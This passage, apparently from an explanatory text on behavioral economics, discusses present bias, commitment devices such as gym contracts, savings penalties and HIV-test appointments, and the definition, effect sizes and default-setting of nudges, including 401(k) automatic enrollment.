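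The members partly understood their bias. They expected to make 11.5 visits without any payment, and those who received no extra payment made 7.2. But they were willing to pay more for the first few dollars of a per-visit bonus than they expected to earn from them, as if they valued the bonus's effect on their behavior. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84. These estimates were almost unrelated to who accepted the contracts.

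Some members first saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered their β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 and made them less likely to commit to more visits, probably because they realized they might miss the threshold and lose the money.

Receiving the 12-visit contract led members to make about 3.5 to 4 more visits, but 35 percent of those who had wanted it missed the target. In the researchers' model, the average person who accepted a contract ended up between $8 and $19 worse off, depending on the threshold. Members lost money when they missed the target, and the threshold led them to delay at first and then go too often at the end. Paying everyone for each visit would have raised attendance by the same amount with less wasted effort.

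These members made each choice once, about an unfamiliar offer, whereas the data entry workers chose targets every day for months. The link between the workers' bias and their choice of targets became clear only with experience. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that repeated choices may be more informative and that their findings may not hold for other activities or contracts.

### Savers who chose too small a penalty

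Even people who know they need a commitment device can choose one that is too weak. Suppose saving costs 10 today and brings 14 later. With β = ½, the 14 counts as 7, so the saver needs a penalty of at least 3 for not saving. A saver who believes their β is 0.6 (β̂ = 0.6) expects the 14 to count as 8.4 and thinks a penalty of 1.6 is enough. They then fail to save, pay the 1.6, and end up worse off than without the contract. A saver with β̂ above 10/14, or about 0.71, sees no need for a penalty.

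More self-knowledge can also discourage people from signing. Suppose there is a one in three chance of an emergency that prevents saving. A sophisticated saver with β = ½ expects to lose 1 in penalties and gain 2.67 from saving, so they sign. With β = 0.1, the penalty would have to be 8.6 to make them save. The expected loss would then be 2.87, which exceeds the gain, so they decline.

John tested these predictions with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. A bank offered half of them an account with fixed regular deposits and a penalty they chose themselves, which went to charity if they defaulted. A quarter could choose an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a savings goal or date. Everyone also had an ordinary account with a small opening balance.

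People with access to the deposit plan had saved 429 pesos (about $10) more than the control group by their goal date, compared with 148 pesos more for those with access to the blocked account. But 55 percent of those who signed up for the deposit plan defaulted, which cost them 150 to 300 pesos, or about a day's wage. Most of the others completed the plan. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened, whereas bad luck would have spread them more evenly over the months.

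John measured self-knowledge by combining observed time inconsistency with how much temptation people reported. Among equally inconsistent people, those with more self-knowledge were less likely to sign up, chose higher penalties when they did, and defaulted less often. She also considers other explanations, including overoptimism about income, conflict within households and pressure from the bank's marketers.

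John's review of other studies shows how often people fail to keep their commitments:

| Commitment | Accepted | Kept to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philippine savers: no withdrawals before reaching a goal | 28% | 10% of those with a goal amount reached it within a year |
| Philippine smokers: lose savings after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Gym users: lose a stake after 14 days without a visit | 12% | 63% |
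| Patients with high blood pressure: pay for checkups in advance | 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Drinkers in India: receive payment only if sober | 49% | 63% |
| Data entry workers: daily target | 36% | 97% |

The data entry workers did much better than the others, probably because they risked half a day's pay and chose low targets. Missing a goal does not prove the commitment did harm, since a smoker who fails the test may still have cut down.

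A commitment that works can be a mistake too. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. If she had forgotten how painful running is when she made the promise, her judgment may be better during the run, when she wants to walk.

### Appointments instead of stakes

Bryan and colleagues call a commitment soft if breaking it has only psychological consequences, and hard if it involves a significant economic penalty or reward. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds among 1,232 men at high risk of HIV, recruited in bars in Zomba, Malawi. One group could book an appointment for a free HIV test and receive a reminder call two days before. A second could stake $1.38, about half the median daily income, on getting tested within two months. A third could do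 both, and a control group could do neither.

In the control group, 11 percent got tested. Offering an appointment raised this by 16 percentage points, offering a stake by 8, and offering both by 18. About half the men accepted the stake, and 64 percent of those who had only the stake lost their money. Across the studies of health commitments that Derksen and colleagues review, people lost their stakes 65 percent of the time on average.

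The appointments also included a reminder and perhaps a sense that somebody was waiting, so their effect does not come from commitment alone. Reminders probably do not explain the whole effect, because 67 percent of the men who got tested after a reminder came on the exact day of their appointment.

The researchers had asked every man, including those who would not get the chance, whether he wanted to stake money. Appointments worked much better for the men who had said yes. Unlike the gym members' choices, the men's answers helped identify who would benefit from a commitment, even though most of those who staked money without an appointment lost it.

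## How do these interventions relate to nudges?

The appointments in Zomba did not rule out any choices, and men who missed them lost no money. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this kind of influence a nudge.

### What counts as a nudge

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is set up that predictably changes people's behavior without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. They also say that a nudge affects real people but that perfectly rational people, whom they call "Econs", would ignore it.

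In *Rethinking nudge*, Mongin and Cozic (2018) argue that these are separate ideas, because an intervention can fit one description and not the other. They also doubt that many of the mistakes Thaler and Sunstein list are irrational. Time inconsistency is one of only two they accept without question, though they warn that people who seem to abandon a plan may have learned something new.

The table applies the definition to the interventions a principal can use. The last column shows whether each intervention would still work on a worker who had learned exactly how they would behave.

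| Intervention | Forbids anything? | Changes incentives? | Must the worker be naive? | Survives explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a tempting option | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Strict deadline | Yes, later work | No | No | Yes |
| Added option that the worker takes, such as a project split into steps | No | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Added option that the worker never takes | No | Not for the tasks the worker does | Usually | Usually not |
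| Fee that the worker never pays | No | Yes, unless it is tiny | Only if the worker wrongly plans to pay it later | Yes, with the same exception |
| Reward for each stage | No | Yes | Not if the worker collects it | Yes, if the worker collects it |
| Default | No | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Reminder | No | No | No | Yes |

Some interventions combine several rows. When the doctoral advisor removes d–e or puts a fee on it, the student still won't start without an option that will go unused, so explaining this to the student would make the plan fail.

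Removing an option is not a nudge, even when it helps the worker. When New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, called his ban on large sodas a nudge, Thaler replied on Twitter that a ban was the opposite of one. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (Hansen, 2016) recounts this exchange and asks how large a fee can be and still count as a nudge. Sunstein counts a 5-cent charge for a plastic bag as a nudge, but a 5-dollar charge would not be one. Task graphs have no natural cutoff either, since a fee can range from a fraction of a unit of effort to an amount that works as a prohibition.

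Adding an option can fit the wording of the definition and still mislead. Suppose again that the only route to the degree is s-a-d-t, and the advisor adds a shortcut from a that takes 4 units of effort. The shortcut forbids nothing and leaves the other projects unchanged, and Mongin and Cozic read the definition as allowing new options. But the student starts because they expect to spend 10 units of effort, and ends up spending 13.

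Thaler and Sunstein also describe a nudge as something a perfectly rational person would ignore. The shortcut does not fit this description, because a perfectly rational student would take it and save 3 units of effort. It is also not a nudge by Hansen's stricter definition, under which a nudge cannot work by adding an option that would matter to a rational person.

### Why a present-biased worker stays with a default

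A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Many American employers offer a retirement savings account called a 401(k). Under standard enrollment, new employees save nothing until they sign up, while under automatic enrollment they save at a set rate until they opt out. Leaving either default takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a present-biased employee tends to put it off.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models this choice. As with Laibson's chore, the effort varies and each delay causes a loss, here from another month at the wrong savings rate. Suppose the effort is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 70, and the loss is 20 a month. In a month when switching takes 40, a time-consistent employee switches, because waiting would mean a loss of 20 this month and an expected 39 in later effort and losses, a total of 59. A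 sophisticated employee with β = ½ expects 50 in later effort and losses, because they know they will delay again. Waiting therefore counts as ½ × (20 + 50) = 35, which is less than 40, so they wait.

The table gives the average total cost, judged in advance, for employees with different monthly losses. If the employer makes everyone choose at once, the average is 40 for all of them.

| Monthly loss at the default | Time-consistent | Sophisticated, β = ½ |
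| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 29 | 37 |
| 20 | 39 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 53 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |

Forcing a choice never helps the time-consistent employee, who waits only when waiting is worthwhile. It helps the present-biased employee if the monthly loss is between about 7 and 100. Below 7, waiting for a convenient month is better, and above 100 the employee switches at once anyway. A naive employee with β = ½ who loses 20 a month has an average cost of 61, which is higher than the sophisticated employee's. A 2005 working paper by the same researchers likewise finds that naivety strengthens the case for making people choose.

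### When to make people choose

An employer has to set one rule for employees who want different savings rates. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the monthly loss grows with the square of the distance between the default and the employee's best rate. The best rule depends on how much employees differ and how biased they are:

- If the bias is mild and employees want similar rates, the default should be in the middle of those rates.
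- If the bias is mild but employees want very different rates, the default should be to one side. Employees far from it then have a strong reason to leave at once, and those near it can wait for a convenient month.
- If the bias is strong, the employer should make everyone choose, even if employees differ only a little.

The second rule conflicts with Sunstein and Thaler's view that a good default is one that few people opt out of. The model assumes that employees know which savings rate suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save but not of how to invest the money, so they would keep a default for the choice of funds.

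"Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions" (Carroll et al., 2009) tests the effect of a forced choice with data from a large financial company that had introduced one by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). The company then switched to telephone enrollment, and employees who did nothing were not enrolled.

After three months, 69 percent of those who had to return the form had joined, compared with 41 percent of those hired a year later. The later group took 30 months to reach 69 percent. Employees who had to decide quickly chose savings rates close to those that the later group chose after 30 months, so they did not choose more haphazardly.

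The comparison is not a clean experiment because other things changed at the same time, including the move from paper to telephone. But most of the other changes made the plan more attractive, which should have raised enrollment in the later group.

The form worked like a soft deadline. Employees who ignored it got a reminder and then simply stayed out of the plan, but only 5 percent failed to return it.

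A reminder alone seems to do much less. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees of another company who had not joined its 401(k) and who received a survey about saving. Of the 123 who answered, and so had certainly thought about the plan, 3.3 percent joined within four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who did not answer. This fits the model, in which employees know what they are losing and still wait. But the group that answered was small, and the survey contained no request to join.

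Making the switch easier worked better. Other companies let employees join by signing a postcard with a savings rate and investments already filled in, or through a simplified website. This raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points.

### How large the effects of nudges are

Researchers often measure a nudge's effect by d, the difference between average outcomes with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and reported an average d of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. At that size, the average person who receives the nudge does more of the desired behavior than about 67 percent of people who do not receive it.

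Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many such results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. The estimate was about zero for nudges that provide information or help people follow through, such as reminders, and 0.12 (plausible range 0 to 0.43) for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults.

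In a separate letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed the original conclusion and reported a corrected average of −0.01.

Some nudges could work even if the average effect is near zero. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the Replication Index blog, points out that both corrections imply large differences between nudges and assume that the true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, a bell curve centered on zero requires many unpublished negative ones. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing little and a few doing a lot. Using only the positive results, the post estimates an average effect of 0.37.

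The average among positive effects is of little use to a principal planning a new nudge, who cannot know in advance that its effect will be positive. Whenever effects vary widely around zero, the positive ones have a sizable average. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, conclude that researchers still cannot reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, fail or backfire.

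Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos used the complete records of two nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments, so that their data would include unpublished trials. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, their 2022 paper covers 126 trials with 23 million people. On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 8 percent. The average effect in studies published in academic journals was 8.7 points, or 33 percent. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and to studies that were too small.

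The newest evidence does not settle the size of the average effect. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a study that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average d was 0.27, but it fell to almost exactly zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. According to the study, such corrections can go too far.

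The effects of nudges also fade. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) combined 42 publications on nudges toward environmentally friendly behavior and found an average effect of 0.30. The effects were statistically significant up to 60 days after the intervention and varied more after that.

### What automatic saving adds in the long run

Automatic enrollment, a type of default, can initially raise the share of new employees in a 401(k) by more than 50 percentage points. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this effect remains as people change jobs. It compares about 62,000 employees whom nine companies hired in the year after introducing automatic saving with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

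Automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income. Automatic escalation, which increases the savings rate each year unless the employee objects, added 0.2 percent. Choi and colleagues would have estimated an average effect of 2.6 percent of income for the policies, instead of 0.6, if they had looked only at the first year and assumed that 85 percent of employees accepted the increases, as earlier research had found.

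Much of the difference arises because other employees catch up by joining on their own. Also, only 43 percent of employees accept the first automatic increase, and 29 percent accept the third. Some leave their jobs before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. When people leave, they withdraw 42 percent of the money in these accounts as cash.

Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias explains both the saving and the withdrawals. The employee puts off leaving the plan because opting out takes effort, and later withdraws the money because spending it is immediately attractive. One of their proposals is to make savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw, a restriction that would protect the savings the nudge had built up.

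### When the principal has interests of their own

The definition does not say whom a nudge has to benefit. Thaler and Sunstein mainly defend nudges that make people better off, an approach they call libertarian paternalism, but Mongin and Cozic note that they also allow private nudgers with any kind of interest. Hansen gives the example of supermarkets, which influence what customers buy without being libertarian paternalists. He would reserve that label for nudges that serve people's self-declared interests. Similarly, an employer who influences workers' choices to get more work for less pay is not acting as a libertarian paternalist.

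The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that people should be able to detect a nudge if they wish to, but also that nudges "work best in the dark". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* by combining 23 publications that compared nudges with and without a message disclosing them. Disclosure did not weaken the nudges and on average slightly strengthened them (by 0.12 standard deviations), but this advantage disappeared in most corrections for publication bias and in the studies that also had a group without any nudge. Defaults made up 88 percent of the results, and only two of the effects came from field experiments.

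This evidence supports the claim that a default still works after it is explained, but it has little bearing on unused options, which work because the worker mispredicts what they will choose. If the worker fully believed an honest explanation, an unused option would stop working, but in practice it might not. The gym members' β̂ fell only slightly when they learned that people overestimate their attendance, while the doctoral student's would have to fall to ½ before the shortcut stopped working. An advisor could probably tell students that most people who plan to take the shortcut never do, and many would still start, expecting to be the exception.

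An easy exit also protects present-biased people less than others. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, by Beshears, Guo and colleagues, studies a plan in which the employer added money only to contributions above 12 percent of income. Staying at the 12 percent default was therefore probably a mistake for most employees, but a quarter were still there after a year. Their incomes were about a third lower than expected.

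A principal who profits when people stay can exploit this by making it slightly more tedious to leave. In the savings example with a monthly loss of 20, suppose the employer adds 10 to the effort of switching in every month. The time-consistent employee still has an 82 percent chance of switching in any month, because the extra effort is the same whenever they do it. For the sophisticated employee with β = ½, the chance falls from 42 to 37 percent, because they count the extra effort in full if they switch today but only by half if they wait.

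Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But a present-biased worker may prefer one thing in advance and another on the day, and economists usually favor the earlier preference. Carroll and colleagues offer a practical argument for this. If a worker is asked about a rule that takes effect a month later, present bias scales down all its consequences equally, so the worker would judge it by their long-run preferences whatever the date.

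An employer could therefore ask workers today which deadlines they want next quarter. But naive workers would still turn down deadlines they need.
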